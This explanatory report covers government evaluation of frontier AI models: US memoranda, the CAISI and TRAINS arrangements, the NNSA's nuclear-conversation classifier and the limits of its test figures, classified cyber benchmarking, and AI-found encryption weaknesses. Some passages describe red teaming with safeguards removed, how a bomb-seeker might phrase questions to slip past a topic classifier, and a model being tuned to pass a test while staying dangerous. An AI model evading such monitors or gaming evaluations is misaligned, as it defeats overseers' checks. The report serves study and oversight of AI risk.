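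The dispute was about military uses of Claude, including surveillance and autonomous weapons, and had nothing to do with nuclear testing. It is not publicly clear whether it ended the NNSA's tests of Claude. Anthropic later mentioned that unnamed government organisations had tested Claude Mythos Preview, but some or all of them could have been British.

### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

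In October 2024, six months after the NNSA began testing Claude, President Joe Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, to settle which agency should test for which risks. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, would be the AI companies' main contact and lead voluntary, unclassified tests before release, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and the danger of models acting on their own. The NSA would run classified cyber tests through its AI Security Center. The Department of Energy would lead on nuclear and radiological risk, mainly through the NNSA.

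The nuclear instructions were the most detailed. The NNSA was to seek facilities where testers could use Restricted Data and classified threat information. It was also to seek the legal and technical means to move companies' models there quickly. Within 180 days, the department was to show that it could complete an initial evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. The department would test the model largely as received and, where appropriate, with extra training that might bring out hidden abilities.

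Biden also wanted automated tests and a way for experts to question models by hand. An automated test can only measure a hazard that someone has already thought of, whereas a weapons designer who talks freely with a model may see it solve a problem that nobody had thought to test for. At least once a year, the department was to tell the president whether its test methods were adequate. An honest answer would have covered what the testers could have missed, which the rest of a safety case tends to omit.

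Less was planned for chemical and biological weapons. Several agencies were to write a roadmap for classified tests within 210 days, and the Department of Energy was to set up a pilot project within 270. In the roadmap, the agencies had to consider how to stop anyone from mistaking the tests for weapons development. An international treaty bans biological weapons programmes, and a government laboratory could appear to be running one if it asked a model for a weapon design and then checked whether the design would work.

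Agencies had 30 days to share their results with the AI Safety Institute, within the limits of classification. If an agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would pass the finding on to the developer. A company would therefore have dealt with one office, even when the evidence came from the NSA or a nuclear laboratory.

This division of labour is no longer presidential policy. All the testing deadlines fell after Biden left office in January 2025, and on 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump rescinded NSM-25 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum is mostly about getting AI into military and intelligence work. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

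NSPM-11 still provides for some cooperation on testing. It gave the Departments of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint red teaming, shared threat intelligence and help with vetting staff. But the stated aim is to secure American AI technology, including against rivals who copy a model by training on its answers. The memorandum is not addressed to the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, and its public text does not assign anyone to look for ways a model could help build a weapon. Trump also promised a classified annex, which may assign this work.

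Other rules preserve part of the old arrangement. The Department of Energy controls Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act, regardless of what a presidential memorandum says about AI, and a June 2026 executive order has the NSA set a secret threshold for cyber capability and judge models against it. CAISI still leads unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from its parent institute, NIST, that uses the unit's new name. The published duty to share results within 30 days seems to have gone, so no public rule now obliges a nuclear laboratory that finds something alarming in a model to tell the office that deals with the company.

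### TRAINS and the CAISI agreements

CAISI works with the agencies that hold classified information mainly through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The Commerce Department announced the taskforce in November 2024, and it has outlasted the memorandum that inspired it. The first members were the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) names ten participating laboratories, including all three nuclear weapons laboratories. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

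Members of the taskforce are supposed to develop new tests together, assess risks jointly and run red-teaming exercises. The mix of people from different agencies is the most promising part for identifying hazards, because some attacks involve more than one agency's field. A specialist in either cyber security or nuclear material, for example, might overlook a cyber attack on a plant that handles nuclear material. But members may not be able to speak freely to each other, because the need-to-know rule also applies between agencies. The taskforce has published no account of a hazard that its members found by working together.

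CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the first two, signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. They allow the government to receive major new models before and after public release. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers. By then it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

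NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the newer arrangements. Developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, because testers learn little about a model's capabilities when it refuses to answer. Evaluators from other agencies may take part and give feedback through TRAINS. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, so they can fit more than one of the four designs. For example, a developer might let CAISI's staff test a model over an ordinary connection while a nuclear laboratory tests a copy on the lab's own computers.

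CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. That is a lot for a small office, and it shows that companies do give the government access to models before release. But NIST did not break the total down by developer or hazard, or disclose how many evaluations used classified information. If they all repeated a standard set of cyber tasks, they would be good for measuring progress but might not reveal any new hazards.

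CAISI's position has since become less secure. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that CAISI had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Former officials said the administration had asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, after a White House official complained of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

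The move could help because officials close to the White House may find it easier to get other agencies to share secrets. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear it could also lead to altered or muted findings. Their concern is especially serious for classified tests, because outsiders could not compare a softened summary with the original results.

### OpenAI and Los Alamos

In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a study of whether an AI model could help people with practical laboratory work. They planned to have experts and novices use GPT-4o, which can process images and speech, for standard biological tasks such as growing cells and inserting foreign DNA into them. These tasks are harmless and appear in textbooks, but making a biological weapon would require similar skills.

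The Los Alamos study comes closest to having cleared experts help write an unclassified test. Los Alamos staff who understand biological threats can choose harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, without exposing the model or the participants to secret information. The study was well suited to measuring a known hazard, that AI models could remove the protection that comes from laboratory work being hard to learn from books. It was less likely to reveal an unknown hazard, because the researchers had to choose the tasks in advance.

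Under a second agreement, made in January 2025, OpenAI would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for scientists from the three nuclear weapons laboratories. The planned uses included work on nuclear security, and OpenAI said researchers with security clearances would advise on safety.

The purpose was to help the scientists do research, but such use could also be an effective way to find hazards. A weapons designer who works with a model every day may notice an ability that no tester would have thought to look for. This helps only if the designer recognises the ability as dangerous, reports it, and has a way to get some version of the finding to the company. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has published a procedure for this.

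### Britain and the European Union

UK AISI is part of the British government, which makes working with people who hold classified knowledge easier. The director of GCHQ sat on the advisory board of its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, in 2023. When ministers gave the institute its present name in February 2025, they said it would work with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ. The government has not published who sees which questions and answers in this joint work, so the British arrangement is harder to describe than the NNSA's work with Anthropic.

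The AI Security Institute publishes a good deal about its tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes research on more than 30 advanced systems. The institute's methods include automatically graded questions, simulated computer networks, red teaming by experts, and studies of how much a model helps people do a task. It also has private sets of more than 280 questions each in chemistry and biology. People with PhDs scored 48 per cent in chemistry and 38 per cent in biology, and by 2025 the best models did considerably better on both.

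To prevent misuse, the institute does not publish the details of its high-risk tasks, so readers cannot tell whether a biology question draws on a British intelligence report or a university textbook. The published trends are strong evidence that models are improving at what the institute measures, but they cannot show how much classified knowledge went into choosing what to measure.

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to a model, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce these powers with fines. The United States and Britain know far more than the Commission about weapons and cyber attacks, but their testing institutes generally have to ask companies for access.

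The European Commission has no secret intelligence of its own. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and no state has to supply information if it believes disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The EU's intelligence analysis centre depends largely on what national agencies choose to send. If a French weapons scientist saw that a model had solved a difficult problem in warhead design, France would decide whether to tell the Commission. The Commission can hire experts to model chemical, biological and cyber threats from open sources, and for biology those sources may cover most of the science. For nuclear weapons, the Commission could be unable to tell whether a model's answers were right, even with full legal access to the model.

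### What voluntary testing leaves out

The American and British arrangements are voluntary, so a company can refuse to join, offer a model too late for thorough testing, or hold back a system that it uses only internally. If government experts find a hazard, the CAISI agreements let them inform the developer and encourage it to make "voluntary product improvements", but do not give CAISI the power to stop a release.

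The government can also stop working with a company, as it did when it dropped Anthropic's products in February 2026. NSPM-11 partly addresses this. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but lets them grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". An agency could use an exception to keep testing a model it was no longer allowed to buy, but only if the agency wanted to and the company cooperated with a government that had just cancelled its contracts.

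Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are in one respect the easiest to test with classified knowledge. CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. American testers do not need Z.ai's permission to copy such a model onto a classified computer, remove its safeguards and ask it secret questions, and Z.ai would never know what they asked. But if the testers found a serious hazard, neither they nor Z.ai could recall the copies that other people had already downloaded.

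## How do classified findings reach engineers who have no clearance?

When government experts find a hazard in a classified test, they have to tell the developer enough to deal with it, but most of the engineers who would do the work have no clearance. Officials therefore write a sanitised finding, a version of the result that uncleared people may read. This version leaves out details that the engineers may need.

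The most fully described example is a classifier that Anthropic announced in August 2025. It is a program that separates conversations with Claude that may concern nuclear weapons development from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

### From a secret test to a filter

The classifier is based on a list of risk indicators that the NNSA gave Anthropic after a year of red teaming. Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, told WIRED that the list contains specific topics and technical details, and that the government controls it but has not classified it. That sounds like controlled unclassified information, which an agency can share with a company but not with the public.

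After building the classifier, Anthropic's staff had to test it. They did not want to show users' conversations to a government agency, and the NNSA could not share classified questions. Anthropic says it used invented conversations instead. The NNSA supplied some example prompts (what a user types), and the company used them to generate hundreds more, some dangerous and some harmless, each with an expected label. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, there were more than 300.

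Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. The company then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

Classified knowledge could enter the work a second time during this check. Suppose the company has labelled a prompt harmless because it asks a dull question about machining a metal. A weapons scientist who knows that the question touches on a real design problem can mark the prompt as harmful, and the engineers see the new label without learning the classified reason for it.

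Labels can also leak secrets. If a company submitted two prompts that differed in one detail and the expert labelled them differently, the engineers could work out that the detail mattered. A careful agency might limit the number of corrections, or label a wide range of prompts related to each secret as harmful and accept more false alarms. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has published how it handled this.

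### What the test figures reveal

Anthropic published three results from the synthetic prompts. The classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the nuclear weapons queries, it wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2 per cent of all its labels were correct. The company did not publish how many prompts were harmful, but a reader can calculate it. If h is the harmful share, then

0.948h + (1 − h) = 0.962

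so h = 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73 per cent. With 300 prompts, that makes about 219 harmful and 81 harmless. The classifier would have missed 11 or 12 of the harmful ones. (Since prompts come in whole numbers, the smallest total above 300 that fits all three published figures is 312, with 12 missed.)

Eighty-one harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the classifier wrongly flags a fraction r of harmless conversations, the chance that it flags none of the 81 prompts is (1 − r)⁸¹. That chance falls to 5 per cent when r is about 3.6 per cent. So at 95 per cent confidence, the perfect score is compatible with a classifier that wrongly flags up to about one in 27 harmless nuclear conversations. This limit holds only if the invented prompts resembled what real users write.

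A rate like that matters because dangerous conversations are presumably very rare. If ten of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects were dangerous, the classifier would catch nine or ten of them at the published detection rate. If it also flagged 3.7 per cent of the rest, reviewers would have about 3,700 false alarms to read, and roughly one flag in 400 would be genuine. A false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about 100 false alarms, and about one flag in 12 would be genuine. The first system might overwhelm its reviewers, while a small team could probably run the second. The 81 prompts were too few to show which of the two Anthropic had built. A test on about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms would have shown that it was the second. Prompts are easy to invent, but NNSA staff have to check the labels, and their time is limited.

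Overall accuracy became the headline figure, but it is the least useful of the three because it depends heavily on the mix of prompts. A program that called every prompt harmful would have scored 73 per cent in this test, and one that never flagged anything would score 99.99 per cent on the imaginary traffic above. The figures are also easy to misread. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first described the 5.2 per cent error as harmless conversations labelled harmful, and now carries a correction. All the mistakes were harmful conversations labelled harmless, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

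The detection rate has a different weakness, which more prompts would not fix. The classifier came from the NNSA's indicators, and the test prompts came from its examples. If the agency left a route to a weapon out of the indicators, it probably left it out of the examples too. The 94.8 per cent therefore measures how well the classifier catches the hazards the NNSA chose to share, and it would be the same if an important one were missing.

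### What happened with real users

Anthropic experimentally ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. It soon began flagging harmless conversations about events in the Middle East that had brought nuclear weapons into the news. Anthropic did not specify the events, but Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

These false alarms are consistent with the test, because the people who wrote its harmless prompts had not anticipated a week in which many users wanted to discuss the same bombing. Anthropic acknowledged that real conversations were "more complex and surprising" than its test data. It did not publish the number of false alarms, so nobody outside the company can compare the real rate with the 3.7 per cent limit.

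Anthropic dealt with the problem by adding hierarchical summarisation, which reviews many flagged conversations together. Seen as a group, the conversations were plainly about current events. This is a sensible way to handle a burst of news, but it may miss threats that only someone with secret knowledge would recognise. A summary keeps what seems important to the person or model writing it, so it could drop a dull remark about manufacturing that only a weapons scientist would notice. According to the published account, Anthropic, not the NNSA, decided which of the flagged conversations were benign.

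In Anthropic's one specific example of a successful catch, the classifier flagged deliberately alarming prompts from the company's own red teamers. They did not know about the classifier, so they could not have been writing prompts to suit it. But someone who seriously wanted a bomb would try to sound like a student or a reactor engineer, and would be harder to spot than testers who set out to be alarming. Anthropic has not reported how many real users the classifier caught, if any.

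### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, thinks the project started from a weak premise. She doubts that clean results from a model without sensitive training data show that the testers asked the right questions. *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (Gault, 2025), the WIRED article discussed earlier, also reports her view that such an inconclusive result, combined with common nuclear knowledge, is not enough to build a reliable set of indicators.

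Anthropic replied that much of its safety work, including the classifier, consists of building defences against future risks, which is an argument for acting early. Wendin Smith, speaking for the NNSA, again cited the agency's special expertise, which amounts to a request to trust the people who wrote the questions. Neither addressed whether the questions were comprehensive.

Khlaaf is right about the red teaming, but her objection is weaker against the classifier. The NNSA has designed weapons and studied foreign programmes for decades, so it could have written a good list of what a bomb-maker would ask without ever testing a model. If most of the list came from that older knowledge, it may be much better than Khlaaf supposes, although the year of testing would then have contributed less to it.

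The classifier detects the topic of a conversation, so it can work even when the model has no useful information to give. The AI Now Institute's blunter summary of her position, that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, therefore goes too far. A company would want to know that someone was repeatedly asking for help with a warhead, even if the answers were worthless, and a later model might give better ones.

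Khlaaf also told WIRED that the project assumes, without evidence, that Claude will develop nuclear abilities without further training. This was a fair criticism in 2025. It looks somewhat weaker now that Claude Mythos Preview has found unknown software flaws by itself. The comparison is limited, though, because a model can run a program to see whether an attack works but has no similar way to check a warhead design. Nobody has publicly shown that a model can make similar progress on nuclear weapons.

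Part of the disagreement is over the word "safeguard". AI companies use it for almost any protective measure, as Anthropic did for this project, but it has a narrower meaning in the nuclear field. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) says safeguards aim to deter the spread of nuclear weapons by detecting the misuse of material or technology early. International inspectors do this by measuring stocks of uranium and plutonium, installing cameras and visiting plants. Khlaaf thinks the classifier falls far short of that standard. The comparison is harsh on a tool that only reads text, but the project does lack an equivalent of the international inspectors, who check what a state declares about its material. Only Anthropic and the NNSA have checked the classifier.

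### What officials can pass on, and what they leave out

A list of indicators suits engineers who are building a filter, because they can turn each item directly into something the software looks for. But the list doesn't give the reasons behind the items, so engineers may be unable to tell a central item from a marginal one, or to extend the list when users find new ways of asking. The list also partly reveals what worries the government, so even an unclassified version has to stay within a small group. Anyone who can question the finished filter and see what it blocks could reconstruct part of the list, which is a reason to flag conversations silently.

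Officials can instead name a hazard without explaining how it works. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) does this, although it came from an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and not from a secret test. The Forum held workshops in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation. The experts there considered the most severe outcomes to be the theft of enough nuclear material for a device and sabotage that releases a lot of radiation. They thought AI might help attackers combine scattered public facts about a site, plan and refine an attack, or deceive the staff.

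An engineer who reads this knows roughly where to look but has to guess what to test. The Forum had hoped to avoid classified weapons knowledge by concentrating on the security of nuclear sites and materials, but it found that much of the information about the sites' weaknesses is also sensitive or classified. It concluded that without this information, developers have trouble working out how an attack could happen, designing tests and setting meaningful thresholds.

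The Forum's findings also suggest a possible gap in the NNSA classifier. The Forum's experts regard access to nuclear material as the main obstacle for an attacker, and they found it hard to identify nuclear knowledge that is harmful by itself. Someone planning to steal nuclear material might ask Claude about shift patterns, delivery routes and how to write a convincing email to a guard. A classifier built to recognise weapons development could let all of these questions through. The NNSA may have included such topics in its list of indicators, but Anthropic mentions only weapons development when describing the list.

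A capability threshold defines how much ability is too much. Publishing it with the model's score can be useful, as Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 shows. In a biology trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. The ratio for Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic thought it was too close to rule out the danger.

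Because readers have both numbers, they can challenge that decision by asking why the threshold is 2.8, or whether a written plan is a good substitute for a real attempt, which Anthropic itself doubts. If the threshold came from classified evidence, officials might be able to publish the number but not the reason for it. Engineers would then know how far they were from the threshold but not which step of the attack it was based on. Often the threshold is secret too. Anthropic withholds some of its own CBRN thresholds and results, though it shares its full assessment with its outside testers. When the US government finalised its cyber tests in August 2026, an official did not immediately say which metrics they would use (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

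An agency reveals the least when it sends only a pass or fail. That result is enough for a decision about release, and officials can usually share it widely. But if a model fails, its engineers do not know what to fix. The company could keep changing and resubmitting the model until it passed, and might end up with one that does well on the test but is still dangerous. A pass also does not indicate whether the examination was thorough or superficial.

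For Claude, the NNSA sent Anthropic high-level metrics and guidance as well as the indicator list, so Anthropic received more than a verdict. The public did not receive even a verdict on nuclear risk. The system card gives readers more information on biological risk, but it is sometimes vague there too. For example, it describes Claude Sonnet 4 as showing improvement in some parts of the path to a biological weapon but does not name those parts.

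An agency that sends its findings in only one form will leave some of the developer's staff without what they need. People who build filters need indicators, people who design the next test need to know which hazard to test for, and the executive who decides whether to release the model may need only the verdict and some reason to believe it.

### Have other developers adopted the indicators?

Anthropic wanted other companies to copy the classifier. It planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool. More than a year later, no other developer appears to have announced that it uses the NNSA's list.

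The Frontier Model Forum's published work contains little sign of adoption. Its 2026 paper links to Anthropic's account as an example of how a developer might flag conversations, but does not report that any member has done so. Its nuclear workstream's web page mentions the classifier only through a link to a news story. This is weak evidence against adoption, because the Forum releases nuclear material only after careful expert review, and a company may see little to gain from telling attackers what it watches for.

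OpenAI had nine specialists in nuclear and radiological subjects question a version of its o1 model that had not been trained to refuse. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI said it hoped its work with the laboratories would grow into wider cooperation on CBRN risks. It has not said that this work has given it the NNSA's indicators or a similar list.

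It was probably optimistic to say that other companies could "easily" do the same. The government controls the list, so another company would presumably need an arrangement with the NNSA to receive it. It would then have to build a classifier for its own users and find government experts with time to check the labels. A developer that releases its model's weights could not protect the downloaded copies this way, because the classifier runs on the company's servers and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

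Anthropic, the only known user of the list, has also fallen out with the government that wrote it. After President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in February 2026, an NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company and its uses of the technology. The classifier keeps working after a contract ends, but without the NNSA's help, Anthropic's staff cannot add indicators that depend on classified knowledge or have cleared experts check new labels. Neither side has said publicly whether the NNSA is still willing to help.

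## What is known about the secret US testing of AI cyber capabilities?

The United States has set up a standing process, open in principle to any AI developer, for classified tests of AI models' cyber attack capabilities. The NNSA's tests of AI models for nuclear hazards, by contrast, began as an arrangement between one agency and one company. The three-page executive order behind the cyber tests is public, but almost everything officials have written to carry it out is secret.

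### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. The legal website Mondaq traces it to the arrival of models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, such as Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up a testing process and a framework for working with developers. The Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, share the lead.

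The tests are a "classified benchmarking process", a secret set of standard tests for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting CISA and White House officials. Read strictly, the order's wording covers only where to set the threshold, but it names nobody else to apply it to particular models, so the director probably does both. Agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company could learn its result without learning the threshold.

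Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", organisations that the government helps choose and that get the model early to strengthen their defences. The 30 days are counted back from that release, and the order sets no interval between it and a public launch. News stories often describe the arrangement simply as access 30 days before release.

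All of this is voluntary. Section 3 ends with a clause that it must not be read as authorising a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Under a later clause, the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot sue under the order. On paper, however, the designation does not oblige the developer to do anything.

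The scheme also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone grow a dangerous pathogen would not become a covered frontier model. Chemical and biological testing still depends on CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme could miss a hazard if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The NSA's deputy director has said that they would like access to all models, which a voluntary scheme cannot guarantee.

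It is also unclear whether all three lead agencies can do the work. The order provides no new money, and the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. That leaves the NSA with most of the expertise and probably most of the influence.

### How voluntary is it in practice?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a much stronger power. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), which opened its lawsuit over the framework, describes a directive that the Commerce Department's export control bureau sent to Anthropic on 12 June. Within 90 minutes, the company suspended worldwide public access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau relied on an export control power that, according to the complaint, nobody had used before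 to control access to an AI model. Organisations on a government-approved list got Mythos 5 back first, and the bureau lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

A company that has seen this happen to a competitor may not feel free to refuse a "voluntary" test. The Congressional Research Service likewise suggests that Congress consider how the suspension might affect companies' compliance with the order.

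In December, Axios published the most serious report about the tests, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and he compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

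If VandeHei is right, the tests have had consequences that the published order does not provide for. But he named no models, companies or sources. "Rejected" could mean that officials forbade a release, advised against it, or refused to let the trusted partners have the model. It is also unknown whether the models failed the classified benchmark or worried officials for some other reason.

### CAISI stops publishing

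While the NSA's role grew, the administration reportedly told CAISI, the main public source of government test results, to stop publishing its findings on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The Wall Street Journal first reported this on 9 June, a week after the executive order.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a 26 June letter addressed to the National Cyber Director and the White House science adviser (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement and praised its expertise. But he argued that open findings help later researchers, and that CAISI had warned American businesses in its reports about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He asked the White House to let CAISI and the NSA work together and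 to allow publication "to the extent possible".

The DeepSeek reports are a good test of the reasons for the halt. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a foreign intelligence service can test the models itself. An evaluation of such a model therefore reveals little that an adversary could not find out, unless the tests themselves are sensitive. Secrecy is much easier to justify for an unreleased American model.

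Members of Congress were asking about the missing reports again in August, according to ABC News, and CAISI does not appear to have resumed publication since. In October, the company Scale AI announced a chemistry test it had developed with CAISI, but Scale rather than CAISI published the results, and they do not cover cyber attacks.

### The secret framework in court

The White House announced the finished framework on 3 August without releasing it, as Wang reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The next day, officials went through the document with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that staff from the chipmaker Nvidia took part, that the meetings covered open-source models, and that uninvited companies still lacked information about the framework. It was unclear whether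 any foreign government could become a trusted partner. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the document was still unpublished on 10 September.

At first, officials did not call the framework classified. According to the complaint, a White House official said that the unclassified status of such things "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The executive order requires the benchmarking process to be secret but does not specify whether the framework should be public.

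Protect Democracy asked four agencies on 7 August, under the Freedom of Information Act, for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms they had agreed to and the legal authority for the scheme. It sued on 1 September, and Allen (2026) explained the group's reasons in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Allen wants the government to test frontier models rigorously, but does not trust this administration to choose fairly between companies while its rules are secret.

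In a quick first response, the government had handed over 132 heavily redacted pages by 15 September, which the group gave to the AI critic Gary Marcus. His article about them, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, is subtitled "Very partly" (Marcus, 2026).

The group then narrowed its request, and on 30 October the government refused what remained. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of withheld documents, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. A draft executive order from May takes up another seven pages and is the only record the government offered on the scheme's legal authority. The other 46 pages are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before its release.

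The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which protects only properly classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August. Officials may have classified the document later, which the rules allow under strict conditions, or the official may have been mistaken. Perhaps only some passages are classified, but then the agencies should normally release the rest, and they told Protect Democracy that no part could be separated and released.

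According to Bot Mutiny, a small news site, the government warned in its letter of "grave damage" to national security. This wording matches neither the standard for Secret information ("serious" damage) nor the one for Top Secret ("exceptionally grave" damage), so it does not show how sensitive officials think the framework is. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by early November, and none appears to have followed.

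### The encryption findings

The best public example of how the NSA handles an AI hazard involves encryption. AI companies found the problem, and the agency judged how serious it was.

According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI over the summer that their models were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. VandeHei was unsure whether all of them did, but a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites two people who said all three had. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, according to one of the two people, and Google's nearly stopped in November.

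The public learned of this on 2 December, when the NSA urged the owners of national security systems to replace vulnerable encryption immediately. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, noted that the agency named no companies or algorithms. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A weakness therefore matters before anyone can exploit it, because a message stored today could become readable in five years.

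On the same day, two official notices gave different impressions of the danger. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes a notice the NSA issued alone, calling the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a joint statement, three agencies, including the NSA, reported no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices.

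Both could be true, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the best known attack on a cipher takes 2¹²⁸ steps, and a model finds one that takes 2¹⁰⁰. The new attack is about 270 million times faster, which any cryptographer would call a serious weakness. But a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to finish it. If further work cut the attack to 2⁸⁰ steps, the same computer would finish in two weeks. To judge the danger, a reader would need to know roughly how many steps the real attacks take and how fast they are improving, and neither notice gave these figures.

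On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics to withstand quantum computers. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

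This was reassuring, but it was not independent confirmation, because the companies had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements that day as a coordinated effort to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. Outsiders were given the conclusion agreed on by the people who knew the details, but not the evidence behind it.

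Another discovery that week was handled more openly. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Two days later, Sabin reported that a newly formed panel of independent cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, had concluded that the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Rumours of a disaster had spread online, and people with no connection to Anthropic or the government could explain why they were wrong. No outsider could do the same for the secret findings, which the joint statement says are unrelated to this attack.

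The NSA is probably better placed than anyone else to judge the secret findings, because it can compare them with its own unpublished work. But it also reads foreign communications, so it may gain from a weakness that stays secret and unfixed. VandeHei says that in this case it warned the public sooner than the companies had expected, which counts in its favour. He regards the cooperation as smart and proactive.

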